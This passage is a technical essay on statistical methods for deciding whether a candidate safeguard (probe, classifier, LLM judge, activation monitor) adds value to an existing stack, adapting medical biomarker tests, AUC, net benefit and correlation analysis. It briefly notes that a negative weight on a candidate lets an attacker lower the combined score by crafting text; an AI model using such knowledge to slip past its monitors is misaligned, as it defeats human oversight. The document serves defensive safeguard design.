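Vickers and colleagues simulated its use on nested models. Each sample had 500 patients, about half of them with the disease. An established marker and a new one were both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means were 0 to 0.3 higher in patients with the disease. The correlation between the markers ranged from 0 to 0.5. For each setting, the researchers generated 2,000 samples, fitted both logistic models to each, and counted how often each test gave p < 0.05. The results below are for uncorrelated markers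 and an established marker whose mean was 0.3 higher in patients with the disease.

| Difference in the new marker's average | Likelihood-ratio test | Wald test | DeLong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless marker) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 59.5% | 59.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 35.9% |

A useless marker should appear significant in 5% of samples. Across all the settings, it did so in 4.3% to 5.9% of samples with the likelihood-ratio test and in at most 0.6% with the DeLong test. The DeLong test therefore has much less power, the probability of detecting a marker that really helps. Its power also fell as the established marker improved. With a difference of 0.3 in the new marker, the DeLong test detected the improvement in 58% of samples when the established marker was useless and in 36% when the established marker was equally good. The likelihood-ratio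 test detected it in about 91% of samples in both cases.

The established marker in these simulations had an AUC below 0.6, and baseline stacks are usually much stronger than that. Pepe and colleagues found that the DeLong test also often missed a useful marker when the baseline AUC was 0.70. In samples of 100 patients with the disease and 900 without, it detected a moderately useful marker 28% of the time, compared with 91% for the Wald test.

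Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, traced the failure to two sources of bias. One is that the DeLong formula treats different patients' scores as independent. Scores from a fitted model aren't, because they all use the same estimated coefficients. If the estimate of b₂ is too high, it affects every patient's score. In one set of simulations, the correlations between different patients' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.50.

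The other bias comes from the sign of the coefficient b₂. With a single medical test, researchers know beforehand whether high values indicate disease, so a useless test is equally likely to raise or lower the AUC. In a regression, b₂ takes whichever sign fits the sample better. As a result, a useless marker lowered the AUC on the data used for fitting in only about 20% of the simulations, instead of half.

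With a useless marker, the DeLong statistic should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the simulations, its mean was 0.353 and its variance 0.232. The higher mean alone would produce too many false positives, but the small variance more than offsets it. The usual cutoff of 1.96 is more than three of the statistic's actual standard deviations above its mean. Doubling the sample from 250 to 500 didn't help, since neither bias shrinks as the sample grows.

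*Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) gave a more general reason. When the new marker is useless, the difference between the AUCs has a degenerate distribution instead of a normal one. As the sample grows, b₂ approaches zero and the two models rank the patients in almost the same order, which removes most of the random variation that the DeLong test assumes.

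Demler and colleagues recommend testing the new marker's coefficient first and estimating the change in AUC, with a confidence interval, only if the coefficient is significant. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, a recent study of blood-count measures in women with abnormal bleeding, takes this approach. Its main test is the likelihood-ratio test, and it reports DeLong p-values only for comparison with older studies.

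### AUC tests that work

The DeLong test can fail without the AUC being a bad measure. The test is designed to compare two fixed models on cases that weren't used to train them. Vickers and colleagues, who had written that comparing AUCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties", refitted the models in every simulated sample and tested them on the same patients. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) argued in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that this misused the test. When they simulated fixed models, the false-positive rate was close to 5%.

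They also showed that a valid AUC test is possible on the training data. If the scores are normally distributed in both groups with the same covariances, the AUC of the best linear combination depends only on the distance between the group averages, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the scores. C. R. Rao's 1948 F test can check whether a new marker increases that distance, and it is exact at any sample size under these assumptions.

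The likelihood-ratio test relies on large samples and can give too many false positives in small ones. Chen and colleagues simulated adding a useless sixteenth marker to fifteen others. With only 90 patients, 30 of them with the disease, the marker was significant in 10.3% of samples under the likelihood-ratio test, 7.8% under the Wald test and 5.0% under the F test. With 960 patients, all three rates were between 5.1% and 5.5%. A developer with a dozen safeguards and a few dozen harmful cases should therefore distrust a p-value just under 0.05.

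Seshan and colleagues disagree that using separate test data fixes the DeLong test. Training gives even a useless marker a small non-zero coefficient by chance. This adds noise to the baseline model, so the larger model's true AUC is slightly lower. The hypothesis that the two trained models have equal AUCs is therefore different from the hypothesis that the marker has no information. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but argue that a finished model's performance is often what matters.

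I think Chen and colleagues are right when a safeguard is ready to deploy. If the developer has fixed the candidate and the rule for combining it with the baseline, they can test on fresh cases whether the resulting stack ranks them better than the old one. The likelihood-ratio test is more useful earlier, when the developer is deciding whether a candidate is promising enough to add to the stack.

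Seshan and colleagues also built a valid test that needs no separate data. They split the new marker into the part that the baseline predicts linearly and the remainder. They shuffled the remainder among the patients, which destroys any new information, then refitted the models and recalculated the AUC statistic. Repeating this many times shows how the statistic behaves when the marker adds nothing. The test had about the right false-positive rate and almost as much power as the Wald test. In one setting with 500 patients, it detected a useful marker in 53% of samples, compared with 60% for the Wald test and 11% for the DeLong test.

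Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, derived the correct distribution. They chose the coefficients that maximise the AUC. The AUC is flat at its maximum, so a small error in b₂ changes it only in proportion to the square of the error. The difference in AUC caused by a useless marker therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases, and follows a scaled chi-square distribution. For several new markers, it follows a weighted sum of such distributions. The resulting test had false-positive rates between 3.9% and 5.6% in samples of 500, but the Wald test was still more powerful. For example, when the AUC really rose from 0.70 to 0.71, the Wald test detected the improvement 73% of the time and the new test 68%.

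Heller and colleagues' confidence interval for the gain in AUC is more valuable to a developer. When the true gain was small, ordinary 95% intervals contained it as little as 86% of the time. Heller and colleagues calculated the interval for the square root of the gain and then squared its limits, which raised the coverage to between 91% and 97%. They applied the method to 206 patients with pancreatic growths to see whether recent weight loss helps identify the high-risk ones. Weight loss was significant in the regression (p = 0.006) and raised the AUC from 0.794 to 0.813. But the interval for the gain ran from 0.0008 to 0.052, so the true improvement could be anything from almost nothing to quite large.

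### Using the test on safeguards

These statisticians wrote about patients, so the claims below about safeguards are inferences from how the tests work. The examples use invented numbers.

**A duplicate on another scale.** The likelihood-ratio test assumes that the smaller model describes the baseline correctly, and Pepe and colleagues warn that the test may be invalid otherwise. Suppose the baseline is a classifier that gives each case an exactly correct probability of harm. If the developer enters these probabilities directly as x, the model forces the log-odds to rise in a straight line with the probability, and the fit is visibly wrong.

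| Baseline score | Cases | Actually harmful | Harmful according to the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 93.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 96.2 |

If the candidate is the same classifier with its output written as log-odds, it contains no new information, but it lets the larger model fit the cases exactly. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 9.1 (p = 0.003), about the same as in the opening example. The mistake is visible in the AUC, which does not change because the two models rank the cases identically.

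Entering the baseline as log-odds would fix this example. More generally, the developer should allow the baseline term to be nonlinear and check the smaller model's predicted probabilities against the actual rates of harm before adding any candidate. A model of several safeguards may also need interaction terms if a high score from one indicates a different risk of harm when another has flagged the case.

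Comparing a candidate safeguard with a baseline's verdicts alone can make a redundant candidate look valuable if the baseline also produces a score. Suppose the classifier in the table blocks at 0.9 and above, and the developer's logs keep only whether it blocked or allowed each case. The 200 blocked cases include 189 harmful ones, and the 300 allowed cases include 61. If the developer then tests the classifier's own score as a candidate, the likelihood-ratio statistic is about 97. The score adds information to the verdict because it separates the allowed cases with a 1% risk from those with a 50% risk, but the developer already had that information and discarded it. Any candidate whose score is correlated with the discarded one will benefit in the same way. This problem doesn't arise when the baseline produces only a verdict, as a rule filter often does.

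**Near-perfect separation.** Safeguards often separate harmful from harmless test cases almost completely, which makes the Wald test unreliable. Suppose the baseline gives the same score to 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, and the candidate either flags a case or doesn't.

| Candidate flags | Wald ratio | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 90 harmful, 10 harmless | 9.3 | 147 |
| 99 harmful, 1 harmless | 6.5 | 255 |
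| 100 harmful, 0 harmless | undefined | 277 |

The Wald ratio falls as the candidate improves, because the standard error grows faster than the coefficient. With perfect separation, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite. Software that stops after a set number of steps may then print a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error and a p-value near 1, which a reader could mistake for proof that a perfect candidate is useless. The likelihood-ratio statistic keeps rising as the candidate improves, although its p-value is only approximate under perfect separation. If the baseline alone separates the cases perfectly, its log-likelihood is already at the maximum of zero, so no candidate can improve on it and the developer needs harder cases.

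A related mistake is to test a probe on its own training data. The likelihood-ratio test accounts for one added coefficient, but a probe may have thousands of weights, each fitted to the labels. Its score will look informative on the training cases even if the probe has learned only noise. Pepe and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by building their baseline score from patients they excluded from the comparison. A developer should likewise exclude the training cases of every safeguard in the stack, because a baseline classifier scored on its own training cases will look too accurate, and the test will then understate what the candidate adds.

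Very large test sets cause the opposite problem to small ones, because almost every candidate will be significant, however little it adds. Two safeguards are rarely so alike that one has no information beyond the other, and when a candidate has any real information, the likelihood-ratio statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases. If the opening example had 1,000 cases, a candidate that added a hundredth as much information per case as the one in that example would reach about the same statistic with 100,000 cases.

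Slides for a University of Washington statistics course, SISCR (2017), state that it takes far stronger evidence to show that a marker is useful than to show that it is statistically significant. Pepe and colleagues suggest that researchers who test a performance measure should check whether the improvement exceeds a stated minimum rather than zero. *Comparing Genomic Prediction Models by Means of Cross Validation*, a plant-breeding paper, similarly proposes a margin within which two models count as equivalent in practice. Heller and colleagues explain that the Wald test can't be used for this because a given gain in AUC doesn't correspond to any single value of the coefficient. A confidence interval for the gain can be used instead. If a developer decided beforehand that a new safeguard must raise the AUC by at least 0.01, an interval like the one for weight loss, which starts at 0.0008,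 wouldn't justify adding it. For a safeguard that will run at one threshold, the minimum should be a gain in recall at a false-alarm rate that the system can tolerate.

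## How large is the gain at a false-alarm rate the system can afford?

The likelihood-ratio test can show that a candidate carries new information, but a developer deciding whether to run the candidate also needs to know how much more harm the stack will stop with it. Medical researchers most often answer the equivalent question with the change in AUC, the AUC of the larger model minus that of the smaller one.

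### The change in AUC

A baseline with an AUC of 0.99 already ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one 99% of the time, so even a perfect candidate can add at most 0.01 to the AUC. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* points out that a statistically significant marker may hardly raise the AUC of a strong baseline.

If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the effect can be calculated from the separation d, the number of standard deviations by which the average harmful case outscores the average harmless one. The AUC is Φ(d/√2), and recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is Φ(d − 3.09), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the baseline's and the candidate's scores are uncorrelated within each group, their best combination has a separation of √(d₁² + d₂²), where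 d₁ and d₂ are their individual separations. The table below shows the effect of adding one candidate, with a separation of 0.8 and an AUC of 0.71, to each of four baselines.

| Baseline AUC | AUC with candidate | Change in AUC | Baseline recall at 0.1% false alarms | Recall with candidate at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.845 | 0.045 | 2.9% | 4.9% |
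| 0.95 | 0.959 | 0.009 | 22.2% | 26.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.9917 | 0.0017 | 57.9% | 61.6% |

The candidate adds over a hundred times as much AUC to the useless baseline as to the strongest one, but it adds only 1 point of recall to the useless baseline and almost 4 to the strongest. A developer who required an AUC gain of at least 0.01 would add the candidate to the two weaker baselines and reject it for the two stronger ones, where it catches the most extra harm.

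### Recall where the system runs

Nearly all of a safeguard's AUC comes from thresholds that nobody would use. A system that must keep its false-alarm rate below 0.1% uses only the first thousandth of the ROC curve's false-alarm axis, which can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* criticizes AUC for the same reason in medical screening.

Safeguards with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The strongest baseline in the table has an AUC of 0.99 and a recall of 58% at that rate. With the same AUC, its recall would be 85% if its scores for harmful cases were spread twice as widely as its scores for harmless ones, and 16% if they were spread half as widely.

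Even a perfect AUC doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) built ten monitors from the internal activations of GPT-2, a small, old language model. Each monitor detects whether the model is about to name a particular person. All ten had an AUC of 1.00, so some threshold would have separated the test cases almost perfectly. But at the threshold Munigety used when combining monitors, the average false-alarm rate was 1%, and it rose to 3% and 4% when the prompts changed. The AUC stayed at 1.00 because the monitors still ranked the cases correctly.

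One alternative is the partial AUC, the area under the curve across only the relevant range of false-alarm rates. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average recall there. For example, if recall rises steadily from 60% to 90% as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 0.1%, the partial AUC is 0.00075 and the average recall is 75%. The partial AUC is useful when the developer knows the highest tolerable false-alarm rate but hasn't chosen a threshold. Once the threshold is chosen, recall at its false-alarm rate is the better measure, because the partial AUC also includes stricter thresholds that the system won't use. Both measures require the developer to set a limit on false alarms first. That limit has to apply to the whole stack, since a candidate that stays within 0.1% on its own may still push the stack above it.

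### Matching the false alarms

Under a veto rule, a candidate can only add blocks, so recall on a fixed set of cases can never fall, and any candidate can look useful. A candidate that blocked 20% of all requests at random would raise a baseline's recall from 90% to 92% by stopping a fifth of the harmful requests that the baseline missed, but it would also block about a fifth of the harmless requests.

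Real candidates raise far fewer false alarms, but the same problem affects their scores. The following example uses invented figures for a baseline with an adjustable threshold and a candidate that joins it under a veto rule.

| Stack | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 0.10% |
| Baseline with a looser threshold | 91.5% | 0.15% |
| Baseline plus candidate | 92% | 0.15% |

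The candidate's matched gain, which is the recall it adds when the two stacks are compared at the same false-alarm rate, is only 0.5 points. Recall differs by 2 points between the first and last rows, but the developer could have gained 1.5 of those points by loosening the baseline's threshold until the system raised as many false alarms as it does with the candidate.

If the system can't tolerate more than 0.10%, the developer has to tighten the thresholds of the baseline, the candidate or both until the new stack is back at 0.10%, and then compare its recall with 90%. The gain at 0.15% doesn't determine the gain at 0.10%. Many pairs of thresholds will give the same combined false-alarm rate, so the developer should choose a pair on one set of cases and measure recall on another. Otherwise some of the apparent gain will come from choosing the pair that happened to do best on those cases.

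Some baselines, such as rule filters, have no threshold to loosen. But most stacks contain at least one component that outputs a score, and the developer can loosen the threshold on that score. If no component outputs a score, the developer can still compare several candidates with one another at an equal number of added false alarms.

### What the deployed rule delivers

The gain also depends on how the stack combines its scores. In the first table, the recall figures with the candidate assume the best possible combination, which is a weighted average for those scores. Adding the candidate to the strongest baseline this way raises recall from 57.9% to 61.6% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

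Under a veto rule, the two safeguards must share the 0.1% false-alarm rate. If the developer gives the candidate a tenth of it, the candidate's threshold must be so high that it catches only 0.18% of harmful cases. The baseline's threshold must also rise, which lowers its recall to 56.7%. Together they catch 56.8%, about 1 percentage point less than the baseline catches alone with the full 0.1%. Giving the candidate a smaller share reduces the loss, but no split produces a measurable gain.

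A weighted average does better because this candidate's scores are weak evidence. They can change the decision when the baseline's score is borderline, but they rarely justify a block without support from the baseline. A veto rule checks each score separately, so it can benefit only from a candidate whose scores are sometimes nearly conclusive on their own. A rule that matches a command for deleting a production database might be such a candidate.

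A developer should therefore measure two gains at the same false-alarm rate, one for the best combination of scores they can fit and one for the rule they will deploy. If the fitted combination gains a lot and the deployed rule gains little, the developer should change the rule before rejecting the candidate. The logistic regression from the previous section is a suitable combination, provided the developer measures its recall on fresh cases.

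### The price of a false alarm

Matching doesn't help a developer decide whether to accept more false alarms in the first place. For that they need to state how many false alarms one extra catch is worth. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced a way to do this for medical tests in *Decision curve analysis*. They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. A patient who would accept treatment at a 10% risk, but not below it, implicitly considers one missed case as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. If t is this threshold probability and N is the number of people tested, the net benefit is

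net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t).

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, illustrate this with 100 men who might have aggressive prostate cancer. If every man has a biopsy, 25 cancers are found and 75 biopsies are unnecessary. With a new marker, only 72 men would have a biopsy, 22 with cancer and 50 without. If a doctor would perform at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, each unnecessary biopsy offsets a ninth of a cancer found. The net benefit per 100 men is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for a biopsy of everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 with the marker, which is slightly worse. But if the doctor would perform at most five biopsies per cancer, the figures are 6.25 and 9.5, and the marker is clearly better. Plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds gives a decision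 curve, so researchers don't have to find one correct threshold.

A safeguard's net benefit depends on how many legitimate requests the developer is willing to wrongly block to stop one harmful request. Suppose the three stacks in the earlier example each receive 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The last three columns give the net benefit, in harmful requests stopped, for three possible values of that number.

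| Stack | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | One catch worth 1,000 false alarms | Worth 3,000 | Worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 10,000 | 80 | 86.7 | 89 |
| Baseline with a looser threshold | 91.5 | 15,000 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 90 |
| Baseline plus candidate | 92 | 15,000 | 77 | 87 | 90.5 |

Adding the candidate catches 2 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,500 for each extra catch. The baseline's average of about 111 wrongly blocked requests per catch does not reflect this much higher rate.

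If a developer will accept up to 3,000 false alarms per catch, adding the candidate is worthwhile but loosening the baseline's threshold isn't. At 1,000, the unchanged baseline is the best of these three stacks, although the candidate might still help at stricter thresholds. A developer might be willing to block 2,500 legitimate requests to stop one person from making a nerve agent, but not to stop one phishing email. The formula weights all harmful requests equally, so a stack that covers both kinds of harm needs a separate calculation for each.

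The result also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the same recall and false-alarm rates would mean only about 250 false alarms per extra catch. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic, so a developer who counts catches and false alarms directly on such a set will greatly underestimate the number of false alarms per extra catch in real traffic.

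Cook gives the corresponding rule for well-calibrated models, those whose predicted probabilities match the actual rates. If a miss is t times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + t). The 7.5% risk at which American guidelines suggest considering statins therefore implies that a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 2,500 times as bad, the system should block any request with at least a 0.04% chance of being harmful. Cook warns that models must be very precise to distinguish cases at such low risks.

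Munigety did a similar calculation for a system that drafts replies to customers and occasionally confuses two people's names. Munigety assumed that a missed mistake costs $50 and an unnecessary review costs $0.42, so one miss costs as much as 119 false alarms. With mistakes in 2% of queries, the cheapest setup was a single activation monitor. Adding a hand-written rule that could also flag a draft cost more, because Munigety assumed the rule would get 5% of queries wrong. With mistakes in 20% of queries, adding the rule was cheaper. This toy task is unrelated to misuse, but it shows that whether a candidate is worth adding can depend on the rate of harm.

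### The cost of running the candidate

None of these figures includes the cost of running the candidate on every request. Medical statisticians account for the equivalent burden of a new test with the test tradeoff, which is the number of people who must take the test for each additional true positive, after subtracting the harm from any extra false positives. It equals one divided by the increase in net benefit per person.

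In *How to interpret a small increase in AUC with an additional risk*, Baker, Schuit and colleagues (2014) calculated the test tradeoff for a model that predicts whether a woman in labour will need an unplanned operative delivery. Adding measurements taken during labour raised the AUC by only 0.02, and the test tradeoff was between 68 and 124 women per correct prediction, depending on the risk threshold. Baker and colleagues judged this acceptable because collecting the data isn't invasive. An invasive test with the same rise in AUC might not have been worthwhile.

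The invented candidate catches 0.5 more harmful requests per 10 million requests than the baseline at the same false-alarm rate. Its test tradeoff is therefore 20 million runs per extra catch. The 2,500 false alarms above instead count legitimate requests that the system wrongly blocks. Twenty million runs may be practical for a probe, because each one adds so little computation. They could require too much computation for a large language-model judge, unless a cascade sends it only a small share of the traffic.

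### Reclassification measures

Frustration with small changes in AUC led Pencina and colleagues to propose two other measures in 2008, the net reclassification improvement (NRI) and the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). The NRI became so popular that Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, found about 800 papers that mentioned it and cited the original proposal. It counts the cases that the new model moves into a higher or lower risk category:

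NRI = (share of harmful cases moved up − share moved down) + (share of harmless cases moved down − share moved up).

With only two categories, block and allow, the NRI is the change in recall minus the change in the false-alarm rate. The invented candidate would score 0.02 − 0.0005 = 0.0195, a clear improvement by this measure. The NRI gives the 100 harmful requests as much total weight as the 10 million harmless ones, so one catch counts as much as about 100,000 false alarms, a weighting few developers would choose deliberately.

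Kerr and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of heart disease. Adding a measurement of calcium in the coronary arteries gave an NRI of 0.164 at a risk threshold of 10%, the sum of 0.191 for patients who developed heart disease and −0.027 for those who didn't. Because only 3.6% of patients developed it, the new model moved more people into the wrong category than into the right one, by about 2% of all patients.

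A category-free version of the NRI counts every rise or fall in predicted risk, however small. For the candidate in this section's first table, it would be 0.622 with all four baselines. Kerr and colleagues give an example in which it is also 0.622 for baselines with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.99, even though the new marker clearly improves prediction less when the baseline is strong. In that example, the measure depends on the marker's own strength and hardly at all on what the marker adds to the baseline, which is the same weakness a standalone score has.

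The IDI measures how much adding the candidate to the model increases the difference between the average predicted risk of harmful cases and that of harmless ones. Like the category-free NRI, it can rise just because the larger model is overconfident. For example, suppose a test set has 200 cases, half of them harmful. The baseline gives 100 cases a 60% risk and the rest a 40% risk, which is exactly right because the two groups contain 60 and 40 harmful cases. The developer then adds a useless candidate, and the larger model, which is badly fitted, gives the same two groups risks of 90% and 10%.

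| Measure | Baseline | With the useless candidate | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | No change |
| Average risk, harmful minus harmless | 0.04 | 0.16 | IDI of 0.12 |
| Cases moved in the right direction | | 60 of 100 in each group | Category-free NRI of 0.4 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | Worse |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Cook notes that the NRI and IDI aren't proper scoring rules, which is why they can indicate improvement for markers that add nothing.

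Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) showed in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that the NRI is likely to be positive for a useless marker even on a large test set that wasn't used to fit the models. They prefer measures based on the ROC curve, net benefit or the Brier score, because poor calibration can't inflate those. Medical researchers still use the older measures. For example, *Galectin-9, FABP4 and pentraxin-3 are associated with myocardial dysfunction*, a study of heart damage after chemotherapy, reports changes in AUC, IDI and category-free NRI, along with DeLong p-values, which are unreliable for nested models.

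Cook recommends starting with a likelihood-based test and then checking each model's calibration and discrimination (how well it separates cases from non-cases). If doctors already use risk categories, researchers should show who moves between them and check whether the new risk estimates are more accurate for those people. Cook accepts the NRI for such categories, with separate figures for people with and without the disease, but warns that the category-free version can mislead. Researchers should also consider net benefit and confirm any improvement on data they didn't use to fit or select the models.

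Kerr and colleagues are stricter and advise against using the NRI at all with three or more categories. With two, they want researchers to report the changes in the true and false positive rates under their usual names. For a single number, they recommend the improvement in net benefit. The two-category advice suits a safeguard that either blocks or allows a request, since the NRI would only obscure two figures the developer already has.

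Cook's table of movements is still useful for a stack with a third outcome, such as human review. Sending a harmless request to review takes up a reviewer's time and may delay the user, while blocking it denies the request outright. A developer can use the table to weight each movement separately, whereas a single reclassification score would hide these differences.

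## What does correlation between safeguards do to the gain?

The first table in the previous section is for a candidate whose scores are uncorrelated with the baseline's among both harmful and harmless cases. This is rarely true of real safeguards. Correlation can reduce, remove or increase the gain from a candidate, depending on how strong the correlation is and which cases it appears in.

### Over all cases and within each class

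Suppose two safeguards each catch 90% of harmful cases and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. The second safeguard then catches 90% of the harmful cases that the first misses. Yet on a test set that is half harmful, the correlation between their verdicts over the whole set is 0.80, which could make them look nearly redundant. The correlation is high because both safeguards usually block harmful cases and allow harmless ones, as any two accurate safeguards would.

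The overall correlation also depends on the share of cases that are harmful. If only one case in a thousand were harmful, the same two safeguards would have a correlation of 0.07.

A developer should therefore calculate the correlation separately for harmful and harmless cases. Under a veto rule, where either safeguard can block a case, a higher correlation between misses on harmful cases raises the joint miss rate, through the identity given at the start. The stack disturbs fewer users, however, when false alarms on harmless cases are more correlated. Two safeguards that each block 1% of harmless cases together block 1.99% if their false alarms are uncorrelated, but about 1.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

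Under a veto rule, where either safeguard can block, the best addition misses different harmful cases from the baseline but raises false alarms on the same harmless ones. The rule layer that Yang tested missed different harmful cases, but its false alarms did not fall on the same harmless ones. If the stack blocks only when both safeguards fire, the best addition catches the same harmful cases as the baseline and raises false alarms on different harmless ones.

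### The limit on φ

As the first section noted, φ can't reach 1 when the two miss rates differ. Its maximum comes from setting the joint miss rate in the identity to the smaller of the two, which gives, for p₁ ≤ p₂,

maximum φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

Yang's crude blocklist missed 85.7% of harmful actions, and two of the judges each missed 10.5% under the lenient count. The maximum φ between the blocklist and either of these judges is about 0.14, which would mean that the blocklist missed every action the judge missed.

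Dividing φ by its maximum shows where the joint miss rate falls between its value for uncorrelated misses (0) and complete overlap (1). Candidate A from the first section scores 0.89. Yang reports this ratio for each pair. Under the strict count, the median was 0.50 for pairs of judges and 0.02 for the rule layer paired with a judge. The blocklist's ratios with the judges ranged from 0.20 to 0.63, which is much more overlap than its φ values suggest.

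φ also has a lower limit, because the joint miss rate can't fall below zero. When two safeguards never miss the same case, φ equals −√(p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))), which is −0.08 for miss rates of 5% and 10%. Two safeguards with low miss rates therefore can't have a strongly negative φ, and a φ just below zero can mean that they complement each other perfectly.

### Two correlated scores

Scores allow a more general answer than verdicts, because the developer can weight them. Suppose the baseline's score x and the candidate's score y are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, harmful and harmless. Harmful cases score higher on average than harmless ones, by d₁ on the baseline and d₂ on the candidate, and the two scores have correlation ρ within each class.

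The gain comes from the part of y that x doesn't already supply. That part is the remainder r = y − ρx. Within each class, its covariance with x is ρ − ρ = 0 and its variance is 1 − ρ². Its average differs between the classes by d₂ − ρd₁. Measured in its own standard deviations, then, the remainder separates the classes by (d₂ − ρd₁)/√(1 − ρ²). Nothing is lost by using x and r in place of x and y, since y can be recovered from them. Squared separations add for uncorrelated scores, as in the previous section, so the best combination has

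d² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²) and AUC = Φ(d/√2).

Chen and colleagues use the same quantity d, the Mahalanobis distance, for any number of scores. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, give the best combination of two scores, which weights the baseline by (d₁ − ρd₂)/(1 − ρ²) and the candidate by (d₂ − ρd₁)/(1 − ρ²).

In this example, the baseline has d₁ = 2 and an AUC of 0.921, and it catches 13.8% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The candidate has d₂ = 1.2 and an AUC of 0.802 in every row below.

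| ρ | Added to d² | Combined AUC | Recall at 0.1% false alarms | Baseline's weight | Candidate's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.56 | 0.974 | 36.7% | 2.59 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.950 | 22.4% | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.931 | 16.0% | 1.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.921 | 13.8% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.89 | 0.957 | 25.4% | 4.84 | −3.16 |

As the correlation ρ rises from zero, the gain falls to zero and then grows again. It reaches zero at ρ = d₂/d₁, which is 0.6 here. At that point the candidate separates the classes exactly as well as a noisy copy of the baseline would, so its score adds no information to the baseline's. Above a correlation of about 0.88, the candidate adds more than it would with no correlation.

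### When the candidate's weight turns negative

In the last row of the table, the best combination subtracts the candidate's score. A harmless case with a baseline score of 2 has scored unusually high for its class, so with a correlation of 0.9 its candidate score will average 1.8. For a harmful case, a baseline score of 2 is normal, and the candidate score will average 1.2. Among cases with this baseline score, a low candidate score is therefore evidence of harm. The same 0.6 difference applies at every other baseline score. Subtraction helps because the two safeguards share most of their noise, so the candidate's score can be used to estimate that noise and remove it from the baseline's score.

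A veto rule can't use this gain. At any given baseline score, harmless cases are more likely than harmful ones to have a high candidate score, so a veto would mostly flag harmless cases. At the same false-alarm rate, the stack with the veto can do no better than the baseline alone with a looser threshold. This also holds at a correlation of 0.6, where the candidate's weight is zero.

The gain also depends on the correlation in real traffic matching the one the developer measured. If the developer uses the weights from the last row and the real correlation is 0.8, the combined AUC is 0.918, slightly worse than the baseline alone. At a correlation of 0.6, it is only 0.859. Positive weights are less sensitive to such errors. With the weights for zero correlation, the AUC would still be 0.929 if the true correlation were 0.3. Bansal and Pepe warn that a combination with the wrong weights can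 do worse than the original marker.

A negative weight on the candidate also lets anyone lower the combined score by adding text that raises the candidate's score but not the baseline's. A developer who finds a large gain should therefore check the sign of the candidate's weight before relying on the gain.

### What biomarker researchers found

In one study, 27 additional markers for ovarian cancer, many of them good predictors alone, did not improve much on the established marker, CA-125. *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction* (Pinsky and Zhu, 2011) tries to explain this with a model of normally distributed markers. In this model, a marker that performs well alone is still unlikely to add much to the AUC if it is positively correlated with the first marker, but even a nearly useless one can always add something if the correlation is negative.

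Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013), in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, also proved that negative correlation between useful predictors helps when the data are normally distributed. Zero correlation, which developers of safeguards usually hope for, is often worse than nonzero correlation. In the first two rows of the table, for example, the candidate adds more than twice as much to d² at a correlation of −0.3 as at zero.

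*Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* found the same ordering when it added simulated markers to real risk factors. It used data on the 8,491 people from the study that produced the Framingham tool for predicting cardiovascular disease. The new markers raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.024 when they were positively correlated with the standard risk factors, by 0.003 to 0.051 when uncorrelated, and by 0.026 to 0.101 when negatively correlated.

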